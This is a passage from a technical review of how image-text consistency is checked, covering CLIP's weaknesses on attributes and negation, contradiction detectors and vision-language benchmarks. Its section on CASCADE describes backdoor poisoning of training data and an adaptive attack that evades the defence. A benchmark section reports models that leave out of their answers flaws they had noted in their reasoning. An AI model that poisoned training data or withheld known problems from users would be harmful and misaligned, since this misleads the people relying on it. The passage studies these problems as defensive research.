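The encoders had evidently represented the colours, but the single cosine similarity for the whole caption didn't reflect which object had which colour. Accuracy on size and quantity stayed near or below chance, presumably because a crop of one object doesn't show its size relative to other objects or how many there are.

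Matching smaller pieces does not always help. *BindCLIP* (2026) reports that scoring by the best matches between single words and image patches did worse than ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe, another benchmark of altered captions. Such a score measures whether each word matches something in the image, and "black" matches whether the cat or the dog is black. Miranda and colleagues kept "black" and "cat" together in one phrase, which probably explains their better result.

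### Negation

If the word "no" doesn't affect a similarity score, the report "no fracture" may match an X-ray of a broken wrist better than an X-ray of a healthy one. The similarity check would then pass the report when it is false and flag it when it is true.

Alhamoud and colleagues, whose negation tests appeared in section 1, gave CLIP-type models an image and four captions to choose from. The best result was 39%, where chance is 25%. SigLIP and AIMV2, both newer than CLIP, did no better. When captions for chest X-rays contained negation, the performance of two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, dropped by 15.8% and 33.2%.

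Yet CLIP's text encoder does register negation. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the negated versions. At the fourth layer, the probe was at least 99% accurate in all three versions of CLIP that they tested. The probe's weights define a direction *w* in the encoder's internal space, with length 1, and the team moved the states of negated captions along it:

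*h* → (1 − α)*h* + α‖*h*‖*w*

where *h* is the state that summarises the caption and α sets the size of the shift. They then searched 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". A vision-language model judged whether the top result showed the right scene and left out the unwanted object. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, slightly above the 53.1% of a CLIP model that others had trained further on 12 million image-caption pairs with negation.

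The probe shows that the encoder registers a negation somewhere in the caption, but not whether it registers what is negated. The correction also moves every negated caption in the same direction, so it shifts "a dog but no cat" and "a cat but no dog" the same way. That may be one reason nearly half of the top results were still wrong.

### A weakness of principle or of training?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the weakness is one of principle. They offer a proof that no embedding space of CLIP's kind can represent the basic content of images and also handle attributes, spatial relations or negation correctly. For attributes, the proof first derives that the embedding of an image with two objects must be proportional to the sum of the embeddings of the single objects. It then treats a colour as a small shift towards the embedding of the colour word. An image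 of a red car and a black ball therefore has the embedding

[(1 − δ)(*i*(car) + *i*(ball)) + *p* *t*(red) + *q* *t*(black)] / 2

where *i* and *t* stand for image and text embeddings, δ is a small number, and *p* and *q* set the sizes of the shifts. An image of a black car and a red ball has the same four terms in its sum, so the two embeddings are identical and no caption can distinguish them.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on two idealised assumptions. Basic recognition requires only that an image score higher with a text about its content than with an unrelated text, but the proof uses a stricter condition that forces the embedding to lie exactly on the sum. The proof also assumes that "red" shifts a car and a ball in nearly the same direction, so it would not apply to an encoder that gave "red car" its own direction.

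Koishigarina and colleagues present evidence that CLIP's encoders do something of this kind. They trained linear probes to predict the colour of a given object in scenes with two objects and eight possible colours. The probes reached 96% accuracy on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings, but when CLIP's cosine similarity was used to choose between two captions, it was right only 58% of the time. Both embeddings therefore encoded which colour belonged to which object, but in different ways.

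The team then trained a single matrix *A* on captions with swapped attributes, left both encoders unchanged, and replaced the product *v* · *t* with *v* · *At*. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%, but on ARO's attributes only from 63% to 69%.

This contradicts Kang and colleagues' conclusion that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot repair them. The matrix *A* is such a re-projection, and the new score still multiplies one image vector by one text vector. The probe results need some caution, though, because probes still reached 85% on text embeddings from control encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. The image probes also fell to about 60% in scenes with many objects, so a single vector may lack the capacity for a crowded scene.

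Other results also point to training. Kargi and colleagues trained CLIP further on single phrases paired with slightly altered false ones, such as "brown horse" and "white horse". The resulting model, CS-CLIP, still compares two vectors by their cosine, but it scored the correct description higher than the half-truth in 76.4% of cases, up from 34.0%. For negation, the training data are an obvious possible cause. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count in which at most 0.7% of training captions contained a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that those captions often didn't fit their images. *Bi-MCQ* argues that scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on added negated captions still fail, and attributes the problem to how these models define and compare image-text relations.

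Kang and colleagues treat negation separately in their proof and derive that the embedding of "not *x*" must be the exact opposite of the embedding of *x*. Since (−*a*) · (−*b*) = *a* · *b*, "not a car" and "not a dog" are then only as similar as "a car" and "a dog", although both negated phrases are true of almost everything. This is a defect in a representation of meaning, but a consistency check never compares two texts. The check requires "not a car" to score low with an image of a car and higher with an image of a dog, which opposite vectors can provide.

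For attributes and relations, the weakness comes mostly from training and from how the standard score compares embeddings. It is still unclear whether the same is true of negation and crowded scenes. Even after retraining, CS-CLIP scored the half-truth higher in almost a quarter of cases. Training a model on contradictory captions makes its similarity score more like a trained contradiction detector.

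### Finding poisoned training pairs

A similarity score works better when the caption is about the wrong subject altogether, as in backdoor attacks on training data. An attacker adds a small visual pattern, the trigger, to some training images and replaces their captions, so that a photograph of a deer carries the caption "An image of cat". A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to treat any image with the trigger as a cat.

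A plain cosine threshold catches many poisoned pairs, but some clean pairs score just as low. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, published a method in August 2026, called CASCADE, that adjusts the score for each image. A small network *G*, taken from a captioning system, turns the image embedding *v* into a text embedding *G*(*v*) that describes the image. The score is the gap between two cosines:

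Δ = | cos(*v*, *G*(*v*)) − cos(*v*, *t*) |

Suppose the generated text has a cosine of 0.80 with the deer photograph. The gap is 0.06 if the original caption scores 0.74, but 0.45 if "An image of cat" scores 0.35. The generated text shows how high a fitting description of this image would score, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for.

CASCADE fits three overlapping bell curves to the scores of the whole dataset rather than putting one threshold on Δ. It accepts a pair as clean if the pair has a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the curve that covers the lowest scores. It marks the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as suspects and sends the rest to a second stage.

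The second stage uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case among reference cases. Attackers usually write poisoned captions from a few templates about one target, so these captions resemble each other. For each undecided caption, CASCADE computes the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to the captions of the 100 suspects. It also computes this distance for each suspect from the other 99. The *p*-value is

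*p* = (1 + number of suspects at least as distant as the new caption) / 101

If only three suspects are at least as distant, *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. With a threshold ε of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean, because the caption is unlike the poisoned ones. If 60 suspects are at least as distant, *p* is about 0.60 and CASCADE treats the pair as poisoned.

The method guarantees that a poisoned pair passes this test with a probability of at most ε, but it does not limit false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that the suspects are a random sample of the poisoned pairs, whereas CASCADE picks the most extreme pairs as suspects, and 2% to 8% of these were clean. Poisoned pairs that the first stage has accepted are never tested.

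Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs, poisoning 0.5% of the data. With the threshold set to catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE wrongly flagged 5.79% of the clean pairs on average, compared with 45.84% for plain cosine similarity. Their average AUROCs were much closer, at 0.987 and 0.961, because a few poisoned pairs with ordinary scores hardly affect the AUROC, but catching them requires a threshold that also flags many clean pairs. DAO, an earlier method, wrongly flagged 7.85% on average and did better than CASCADE on two of the nine attacks.

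In a collection of this size, 5.79% is about 190,000 clean pairs, which were flagged along with some 16,500 poisoned ones. Fewer than one in ten flagged pairs was poisoned, but this matters little for training data because developers can discard everything flagged. A model trained on the remaining data reached 58.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 0.1%.

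Comparing images with text explains only part of CASCADE's success. When the team used only the first stage, so little clean data remained that accuracy fell to 30.2%, and one of the attacks still succeeded 89% of the time. The second stage compares captions only with other captions, so it relies on the kind of text-only clue described in section 2. The cosines supply the first 100 suspect examples, from which CASCADE learns what the poisoned captions look like.

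An attacker who knows the method can work against both stages. Chen and colleagues optimised a trigger to pull the image embedding towards the target text, much as in the adversarial illusions that Akbarian and colleagues studied. They also replaced the template captions with varied descriptions. The false alarm rate at full detection rose to 11.4%, and the attack succeeded 11.0% of the time with the defence and 78.7% without it.

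According to the paper, CASCADE can't handle poison that changes during training or datasets that keep growing, and it does not readily extend to checking inputs to a finished model in use. A single user request comes without a collection of similar captions to rank it against. The method would also accept the caption "a red car" for a photograph of a blue car, because that caption is nearly as similar to the photograph as the correct one, so the gap Δ stays small.

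## How is a detector trained to recognise contradictions?

A contradiction detector learns from labelled examples, each consisting of an image, a claim and the correct relation between them. Unlike a cosine score, it can learn that a claim with one wrong colour contradicts the image even if everything else matches.

Detectors usually work in three steps. They encode the image and the claim as embeddings *v* and *t*, combine these into one vector *f*, and classify *f*. The classifier, usually a small neural network, computes a score *s* for each of the three relations and converts the scores into probabilities:

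*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)]

Suppose the scores are 1 for "supported", 3 for "contradicted" and 0 for "undecided". The probabilities are then about 11%, 84% and 4%. Training applies a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. The penalty is 0.17 if the correct label is "contradicted" and 3.17 if it is "undecided". Training changes the weights of the classifier, and often those of the encoders, to lower the average penalty over all examples.

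### What difference and product expose

The simplest way to combine two embeddings is concatenation, which places them end to end. Many detectors also include the element-wise difference |*v* − *t*|, which subtracts corresponding entries and drops the sign, and the element-wise product *v* ⊙ *t*, which multiplies corresponding entries.

Suppose an embedding has only two entries. The first is 1 if there is a car, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue.

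| Photograph | Caption | Concatenation | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | "a red car" | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| blue car | "a blue car" | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| red car | "a blue car" | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| blue car | "a red car" | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |

The second entry of the difference is 0 for both consistent pairs and 2 for both contradictory ones, so a classifier needs only one weight to separate them. The second entry of the product works equally well. As section 2 showed, no weighted sum of the concatenation's entries separates them. A network with a hidden layer can still learn the comparison, for example by computing max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*), which equals |*a* − *b*|. The concatenation therefore contains all the information, but the network has to learn the comparison from examples, and real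 embeddings have hundreds of entries.

The difference and product of the image and text embeddings are useful only if matching entries have the same meaning. If the image encoder stored red as 1 and the text encoder stored it as −1, the difference would be largest for consistent pairs. Detectors therefore usually pass the embeddings through learned projections first, which serve a similar purpose to the matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues added to CLIP's score.

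The absolute difference and elementwise product of two embeddings also don't show which input contains more detail. A photograph of a red car, with embedding (1, 1), supports the claim "a car", (1, 0). A black-and-white photograph of a car, (1, 0), neither supports nor contradicts the claim "a red car", (1, 1). Both pairs have the absolute difference (0, 1) and the product (1, 0), so the classifier also needs the original embeddings to distinguish them.

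Kishore, Kumar and Patro (2025), in *Multimodal Fact Checking with Unified Visual, Textual, and Contextual Representations*, use all of these features. Their system, MultiCheck, compares a claim and its image with a piece of written evidence and its image. It concatenates the text and image embeddings of the claim into a vector *c*, does the same for the evidence to get *d*, and gives a small network

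*f* = [ |*c* − *d*|, *c* ⊙ *d*, *c*, *d* ]

The team tested MultiCheck on Factify 2, a collection of claims from news accounts and fact-checking sites, each given one of five labels. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for an earlier system that the team reproduced.

This is weak evidence for using difference and product to check images against text. In *c* and *d*, text entries line up with text entries and image entries with image entries, so the two operations never compare an image with a text. The earlier system already scored 0.98 on refuted claims, and most of the gain came from distinguishing supported claims from those with insufficient evidence. The two systems used different encoders and training settings. Kishore and colleagues credit part of the gain to difference and product, but they report no results for MultiCheck with concatenation alone.

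### Comparing words with parts of an image

One embedding for a whole photograph may not retain the detail that a claim gets wrong. A detector can instead keep a vector for each image region and each word, and compare them before summarising anything. *AlignVE* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) computes the dot product of every region with every word, so 36 regions and a claim of eight words give a table of 288 numbers. Because the table's size varies with the length of the claim, the system condenses it to a fixed 300 numbers by taking averages and maximums over parts of it, and then classifies the result.

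Attention, which section 1 described inside language models, makes the comparison more selective. For a word with vector *h* and regions with vectors *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, it computes

weight of region *i* = exp(*h* · *r*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*h* · *r*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors, and then adds up the regions in proportion to their weights. If the scaled dot products with three regions are 2, 0 and 0, the first region gets a weight of 79% and the others about 11% each. The classifier then receives the word's features together with those of the most relevant part of the picture. Xie and colleagues built this mechanism into their own detector, EVE. Given a beach photograph and the claim "Two children are swimming in the ocean", EVE concentrated on the children and the sand and correctly answered "contradiction".

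*MEVER* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies attention in two stages. First, the words of the evidence draw on the patches of its images, and the words of the claim do the same if the claim comes with images. Attention then connects the evidence with the claim. For one test, the team collected 300 charts from AI papers and 1,200 claims about them, half of which were false. One false claim was that the RoBERTa model is less accurate than the XLNet model when both have ten layers, although the chart shows the opposite.

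MEVER reached an F1 score of 71.6% on these claims when given the correct chart and caption, and 66.3% without the images. Guessing would give about 50%. The charts therefore added about five points, although the claims are about what the charts show. Images helped more on MR2, a collection of online rumours, where they raised the score from 67.5% to 76.0%.

A detector can also learn to locate the words and patches that don't fit. In *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 230,000 news items, about two thirds of which contained a manipulated face, manipulated text or both. Their system has to recognise the manipulation, draw a box around any altered face and mark any altered words.

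After attention has mixed the image and the text, two kinds of decoder compare the parts. Contextual decoders compare each patch with the other patches, and each word with the other words. Semantic decoders compare each patch with a summary of the whole text, and each word with a summary of the whole image. The team chose summaries because a single patch or word often has too little meaning for a direct comparison, and the other input may itself be partly forged. The consistency score of a word with vector *h* and an image summary *g* is

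*c* = ½ [cos(*h*, *g*) + 1]

after both vectors have passed through a small network. Training pushes this score towards 1 for original words and towards 0 for altered ones. In use, the system marks words that score below 0.5. A cosine of 0.6 gives a score of 0.8, and the word passes. A cosine of −0.4 gives 0.3, and the system marks it.

The decoders helped more with locating manipulations than with detecting them. They raised the F1 score for finding altered words from 73.8% to 76.6%, and the average overlap between predicted and true face boxes from 81.2% to 84.1%. The AUROC for recognising manipulated items barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.963. With only the contextual decoders, the overlap for faces was 83.7%, compared with 81.6% for the semantic decoders alone. A pasted face differs from its surroundings in tone and texture, so the system can find it without using the text. Because the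 labels mark manipulation rather than contradiction, a detector trained on them learns to recognise both visual traces of editing and contradictions between image and text.

### SNLI-VE and what its scores mean

Training a detector takes many labelled pairs of images and sentences, and SNLI-VE was the first large collection of such pairs for visual entailment. Xie and colleagues built it from Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and SNLI, a dataset about inference between sentences. For SNLI, crowd workers had read the Flickr30k captions without the photographs and written sentences that each caption supported, contradicted or left undecided. Xie and colleagues replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the sentence and the label. This gave 565,286 pairs with 31,783 photographs, divided almost equally among the three labels.

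They then compared several detectors on the same data, including one that never received the photograph.

| Detector | How it combines photograph and claim | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | receives no photograph | 66.7% |
| Relation network | pairs the claim with each region and adds up the results | 67.6% |
| Caption generator | describes the photograph, then joins the features of both texts | 67.7% |
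| Bottom-up attention | weights ten detected objects by relevance to the claim | 68.9% |
| Top-down attention | weights areas of the photograph by relevance to the claim | 70.3% |
| EVE | uses attention within each input and between them | 71.2% |

Guessing would give 33%, so a detector that saw only the claim achieved most of the best result's gain over guessing. The text dataset already had this bias. Workers who have to invent a false sentence may, for example, habitually write that nobody is there or that everyone is asleep, and a detector can learn such habits. Adding the photographs raised accuracy by 4.5 points, or about 800 of the 17,901 test pairs. EVE made about 13% fewer errors than the claim-only detector.

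Accuracy on such data therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a claim-only detector trained on the same examples. The table is also only modest evidence that attention helps, because differences in implementation can change accuracy just as much. When Do and colleagues ran the bottom-up attention model themselves, it reached 73.0%, higher than EVE and slightly higher than the 72.5% that Cao and colleagues later reported for AlignVE.

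Replacing captions with photographs also made many labels wrong. For example, a worker read a caption about people with flags that didn't mention where they were, so the claim that they were outdoors was labelled "undecided". The photograph shows a street, so the correct label becomes "supported". Do and colleagues cite a check of 171 "undecided" test pairs in which about 31% of the labels were wrong, and they found an error rate of 30.6% in their own sample of 150. The error rate for the other two labels was about 1%.

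The errors limit how high a meaningful accuracy score can be. A third of the test pairs have the label "undecided", so about 11% of all the labels are wrong, and a detector that judged every pair correctly would score about 89%, give or take roughly two points because of the sample size. Yet *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) reports that OFA, a model from 2022, reached 91.2% on this test set. A detector can exceed that limit only by matching some of the wrong labels. OFA had probably learned from equally flawed training data when workers tended to choose "undecided".

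Do and colleagues had three crowd workers relabel each "undecided" pair in the validation and test sets. Only 62% kept their label, while 21% became contradictions and 17% became supported. The team removed pairs that received three different labels. In a sample of 150 relabelled pairs, the error rate had fallen to 12%, and most remaining disagreements were over ambiguous cases. The bottom-up attention model scored 73.0% on the old test labels and 73.2% on the new ones, so its overall accuracy did not reveal that many of the old labels had been wrong.

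At first, the training labels stayed as they were. If they had the same error rates, about 37,000 contradictions in the training set, roughly one in six, were labelled "undecided". A detector trained on such data learns to miss contradictions, particularly those that depend on details a caption would leave out. A later version of the dataset cut the training set from 529,527 to 401,717 pairs.

Pitta and colleagues used this later version to test Llama 3.2 Vision, a general vision-language model from 2024 with 11 billion parameters. Before training on the task, the model labelled 44.5% of the pairs correctly, while always answering "contradiction" would have scored 39%. The model gave that answer for only 9.5% of the pairs, and reordering the three labels in the prompt changed its answer for about half the pairs. When the team replaced every photograph with a black image, accuracy fell only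 to 36.0%. In one case, the model described two people in basketball jerseys in a black image because the claim mentioned basketball players.

Training on the dataset raised accuracy to 83.3%, above the 80.9% of the previous best system. Pitta and colleagues tested only the untrained model with black images, so it is unknown how far the trained model depends on the photographs. They also did not report a claim-only score for the trained model, although Xie and colleagues had reported one seven years earlier for a much less accurate detector.

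### Swapped inputs and edited words

The easiest way to make contradictory examples is to swap whole inputs between examples. The odd-one-out network from section 2, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021 to defend against attacks on a single input, learns from such swaps. Training takes features that belong together, such as those of a video and its sound, and replaces one with a feature from another example, which the network then has to identify. Nobody needs to label the data, because the program that makes the swap records which feature it replaced.

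In use, the network's output controls a set of fusion networks, each of which ignores a different input. If the sound looks suspicious, the system relies mainly on the fusion network that ignores sound. This works best with three or more inputs, for the reason given in section 2. IBM filed a patent application for a related use of consistency between inputs. Later systems, such as the decoders of Li and colleagues, mark suspicious words and regions as well as whole inputs.

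Swapping captions between images at random mostly produces captions about a different subject, and a cosine score alone is often enough to reject them. To teach finer distinctions, developers change one word of a true caption, for example from "a man on a horse" to "a woman on a horse", and label the image and its new caption a contradiction. They can also use such pairs to fine-tune a general vision-language model, as Popordanoska and colleagues did with CLASH.

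Editing a sentence doesn't always preserve or change its label as intended. Chang and colleagues checked samples of test pairs from two automatic editing tools. One replaced words with their opposites, mainly in pairs such as "man" and "woman", and 98.3% of the sampled labels were correct. It produced only 972 pairs, because few captions contain suitable words. The other used a language model to replace words, kept the original labels, and produced 17,730 pairs from the same data. Only 80.3% of the sampled labels were correct, because some replacements reversed the meaning of the sentence.

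One-word edits also create shortcuts, even when every label is correct. Suppose 700 of 1,000 true captions mention a man and 300 a woman. Swapping the two words produces 1,000 false captions, of which 700 mention a woman and 300 a man. A detector that classifies every caption containing "woman" as false and every caption containing "man" as true is right for 1,400 of the 2,000 captions, or 70%, without using the photographs. Developers can remove this shortcut by choosing photographs whose true captions contain the two words equally often.

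Other shortcuts are harder to count. An edited caption may sound odd, or most false claims may contain "not". The annotators who wrote false claims for MEVER's charts took care to avoid such obvious words, yet the version without images still scored well above chance. Images can contain shortcuts too. MultiCheck adds any words it finds in an image to the text, and it treated the mark of the news agency ANI as a sign of a generic press photograph. This led to the right answer for one test item, but for another it made the system dismiss a photograph that supported the claim.

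### Erasing objects from image and text

A claim-only detector shows that a dataset has shortcuts, but not whether a particular finished detector relies on them. Chang and colleagues' testing method, VEglue, examines this by changing the relation between photograph and claim in a controlled way. It starts with a photograph that supports its claim, such as the one of the girl and the seated boy in section 1. A language model splits the claim into descriptions of single objects, and an image model finds the region that each description refers to. Another model can then erase an object and fill the gap with background. VEglue skips objects that overlap too much with their neighbours.

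The method makes three kinds of test:

- It erases the girl from both the photograph and the claim and rewords the rest. The image still supports the claim that a boy is sitting.
- It erases the girl from the photograph only, so the image now contradicts the claim.
- It erases an object that the claim doesn't mention, such as a door. The image still supports the claim.

Chang and colleagues applied these tests to two detectors trained for visual entailment, OFA and ALBEF, and to two general models, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V. The table gives the share of tests that each system failed.

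| System | Object erased from both | Object erased from photograph only | Unmentioned object erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 43.9% | 75.8% | 22.5% |
| ALBEF | 46.1% | 95.1% | 24.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.8% | 82.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4V | 64.0% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

Erasing the girl from the photograph leaves the wording of a supported claim unchanged, so a detector that relies on the wording will still label the claim "supported". ALBEF failed 95.1% of these tests, although it performs well on the standard test set. Erasing the girl from both the photograph and the claim tests for the opposite error. The two still match, but a detector that has learned only typical combinations may no longer recognise the match. This was the hardest test for the two general models.

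Some of these failures are debatable. A system that answers "undecided" when the girl is missing counts as wrong, although section 1 explained why that answer can be reasonable. In a sample the team checked by hand, the expected answer was wrong in about 10% of the tests with an object erased from both sides and 9% of those with an object erased from the photograph only. The figures for GPT-4V come from only 300 tests of each kind. These problems could account for ALBEF's result only if most of its failures were "undecided" answers, and the published failure rates don't separate those from "supported" answers.

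The team then added 80% of the generated tests to the training data of OFA and ALBEF and tested both on the remaining 20%. OFA's accuracy on those tests rose from 52.6% to 99.8% and ALBEF's from 44.9% to 99.2%, while accuracy on the original test set did not fall. But only about 93% of the expected answers were correct, so the retrained detectors must have reproduced most of the errors. They may have learned a new shortcut, using traces of the erasing tool such as an unusually smooth patch of background. A fairer test would use photographs that never contained the object.

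## Do vision-language models notice contradictions without being asked?

A vision-language model receives the image and the text together, so it could report a contradiction between them while answering another question. For example, it could answer a question about the cat in a photograph and add that the caption describes a different cat. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, a few leading models reported contradictions well in simple cases when the instructions allowed for it, but most models usually answered the question without mentioning the conflict.

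### One wrong word in a caption

Popordanoska and colleagues built the 1,289 test cases of CLASH from captioned COCO photographs. A language model changed one object in 655 captions and one attribute, such as a colour or a number, in the other 634, and a person checked each result. For example, a white cat on a red couch becomes a black cat in the caption, and the question is what colour the cat is. The correct answer is "Conflicting information – cannot answer", and the other options are "white", "black" and a third colour.

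The question doesn't hint at a conflict, but the instructions tell the model to choose the last option if the image and the description contradict each other. CLASH therefore measures whether a model finds a conflict after being told that one is possible. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose each option. The remaining answers were unrelated or in the wrong format.

| Model | Conflict | Answer from image | Answer from caption |
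|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.1 | 77.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.2 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 0.1 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

A model that always chose the conflict option would score 100%, so the scores in the first column should be compared with scores on consistent pairs. When the team restored the original captions, InternVL 1.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly, but InstructBLIP answered only 43%. InstructBLIP's 63.9% may therefore come partly from a tendency to choose the conflict option. Results on consistent pairs have been published only for open models, so the false alarm rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are unknown.

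The answer format also matters. When the models had to write a short answer instead of choosing one, GPT-4.1 Mini reported 39.9% of the conflicts and Qwen3-VL 30B reported 19.8%. GPT-5 fell to 81.2%, mainly because it returned more empty answers. LLaVA-1.5-7b reported none.

The team then trained LLaVA-1.5-7b on about 15,000 examples, using the altered or the original caption with equal probability. Its detection rate on written answers rose from 0% to 76.9%, while its accuracy on consistent pairs fell only slightly, from 92.8% to 91.2%. Training on the unfiltered set of 30,000 examples, which included ambiguous ones, raised detection only to 51.8%.

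This training made the model worse at other tasks. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 43.9% on OK-VQA, which tests questions that need outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA, which tests visual reasoning. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest mixing in other training data to prevent this. The gain may be smaller on other material, because one language model wrote the false captions for both training and testing. LLaVA may have learned patterns in that model's writing as well as how to compare captions with images, like the claim-only detectors in section 4.

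### What the wrong answers show

Modality bias is a model's tendency to follow either the image or the text when the two conflict. CLASH reveals this bias because each wrong answer can be traced to the image or the caption. InternVL 1.5 chose the caption's answer about twice as often as the image's, while GPT-4.1 Mini chose the image's answer more than five times as often as the caption's. The bias can change within a model family. Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced, but Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL strongly favoured the image.

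When a model says a cat is white although the caption says it is black, it has usually read the photograph correctly. Qwen3-VL 30B answered according to the photograph in 81.5% of cases, so misreading the image cannot explain most of its failures to report the contradiction. The answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the caption or compared the two and trusted the photograph. The colour alone may be enough for a user who only asked about the cat, but a hospital would need to know that a scan and the patient's file disagree, whichever one the model believes, because the scan may belong to another patient.

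Answers that match the caption are harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the photograph or may have misread it. GPT-5 rarely missed a conflict, but when it did, it chose the caption's answer ten times as often as the image's. It flagged 95% of changed colours but only 76% of changed numbers. It flagged 68% of a separate set of 271 captions with a false spatial relation, such as "left" for "right". This pattern fits a model that relies on the caption when a detail is hard to see. If so, it would be least reliable for X-rays with a faint fracture, where the written report most needs checking.

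### Flawed questions and false descriptions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the hint from the instructions in *MMPCBench*, a benchmark of 3,146 flawed questions in nine subjects, including physics, medicine and finance. They took questions from existing tests and had language models add a flaw, such as a missing image, a vague reference or a contradiction. In one case, a user asks for the name of a structure at the base of the skull but supplies a geometry diagram. GPT-5.2 named a structure anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for the right image.

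A flaw counts as detected only if the answer explicitly says that something is wrong with the input. Three language models judged the answers, and their detection decisions matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. On average, the 14 tested models reported 33.2% of the flaws.

Li and colleagues also score how well a model diagnoses the flaw and what it does about it, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

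quality = detection rate × (diagnosis/2 + remedy/2) / 2

GPT-5.1 detected only 31.7% of the flaws, but it explained those very well, scoring 1.79 for diagnosis and 1.95 for remedy. Its quality score is therefore 31.7 × (0.895 + 0.975)/2, or 29.6.

| Model | Flaws detected, all types | Quality score, contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 60.0% | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 53.3% | 37.9 |
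| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.2% | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.7% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.2% | 10.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 33.2% | 21.0 |

The last column covers 862 contradictions, of which only 284 are between text and image. The others are between two images or within the text, so the column is only a rough measure of how well a model checks images against text. Every question in the benchmark is flawed, so a model that often objects regardless of the question would also score well. The newest models in the table date from late 2025, and later models may behave differently.

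Five of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Li and colleagues checked whether it mentioned the same flaws. In their reasoning, the models mentioned 42% to 51% of the flaws, but in their final answers they mentioned only 15% to 40%. On average, the answers left out 46% of the flaws noted in the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28%, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, a ByteDance model, left out 68%.

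Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' tendency to comply with the request. Some of it may come from the scoring rule, which also counts a silent correction as a miss, though the user still doesn't learn about the conflict. An operator with access to the reasoning can search it for flaws that the answer leaves out, and the model's internal states may contain further traces of them.

*MMPCBench* records whether the model mentions a flaw. In *ChitraMiti*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false description harms the answer. They collected 12,874 geometry problems in Bengali, each with a diagram and a written description of it. In 200 of these, they changed one spatial relation in the description and left the diagram, the question and the numbers unchanged.

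The models tested were Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 4 26B, LLaMA 3.2 11B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They solved between 16.2% and 34.0% of the problems with correct descriptions, and between 11.5% and 22.5% with the false relation. Individual models dropped by 2.2 to 12.0 points.

The strongest model already failed about two thirds of the problems when the description was correct, so the results don't support Reza and colleagues' conclusion that the false text misled even this model on most items. With only 200 problems, a score near 25% also has a margin of error of about six points, so the smallest drops may be due to chance.

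Another of their results is better evidence that the models relied on the description. On the full test set of 1,000 problems, Gemma 4 solved 34.0% both with the diagram and description together and with the description alone. Each of the other four models' scores differed by at most two percentage points between the two conditions. A model that gains so little from the diagram has little basis for noticing that the description is false. However, the test gave no credit for pointing out the conflict, and it limited answers to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

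### When checking is the task

Models also make many mistakes when asked to check a claim. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 469,264 claims about figures in scientific papers, 15,953 of them medical. A language model extracted claims that the papers' authors had drawn from a figure, then altered some to make them false. The tested model receives a claim with the figure and its caption, and decides whether they support it.

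Macro-F1 gives true and false claims equal weight. Among 12 models, the best macro-F1 scores were 73.0% for medicine (GPT-4o mini) and 68.1% for general science (Qwen2.5-VL 7B). GPT-5 mini scored 67.2% and 59.9%. The medical claims contain seven kinds of alteration, and the next table shows two open models' scores for six of them. Each score is presumably the share of false claims that the model rejected.

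| Alteration | Example | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | "no evidence of X" becomes "evidence of X" | 60.0% | 85.8% |
| Number | 2 cm becomes 4 cm | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Attribute | "significant edema" becomes "minimal edema" | 35.3% | 74.8% |
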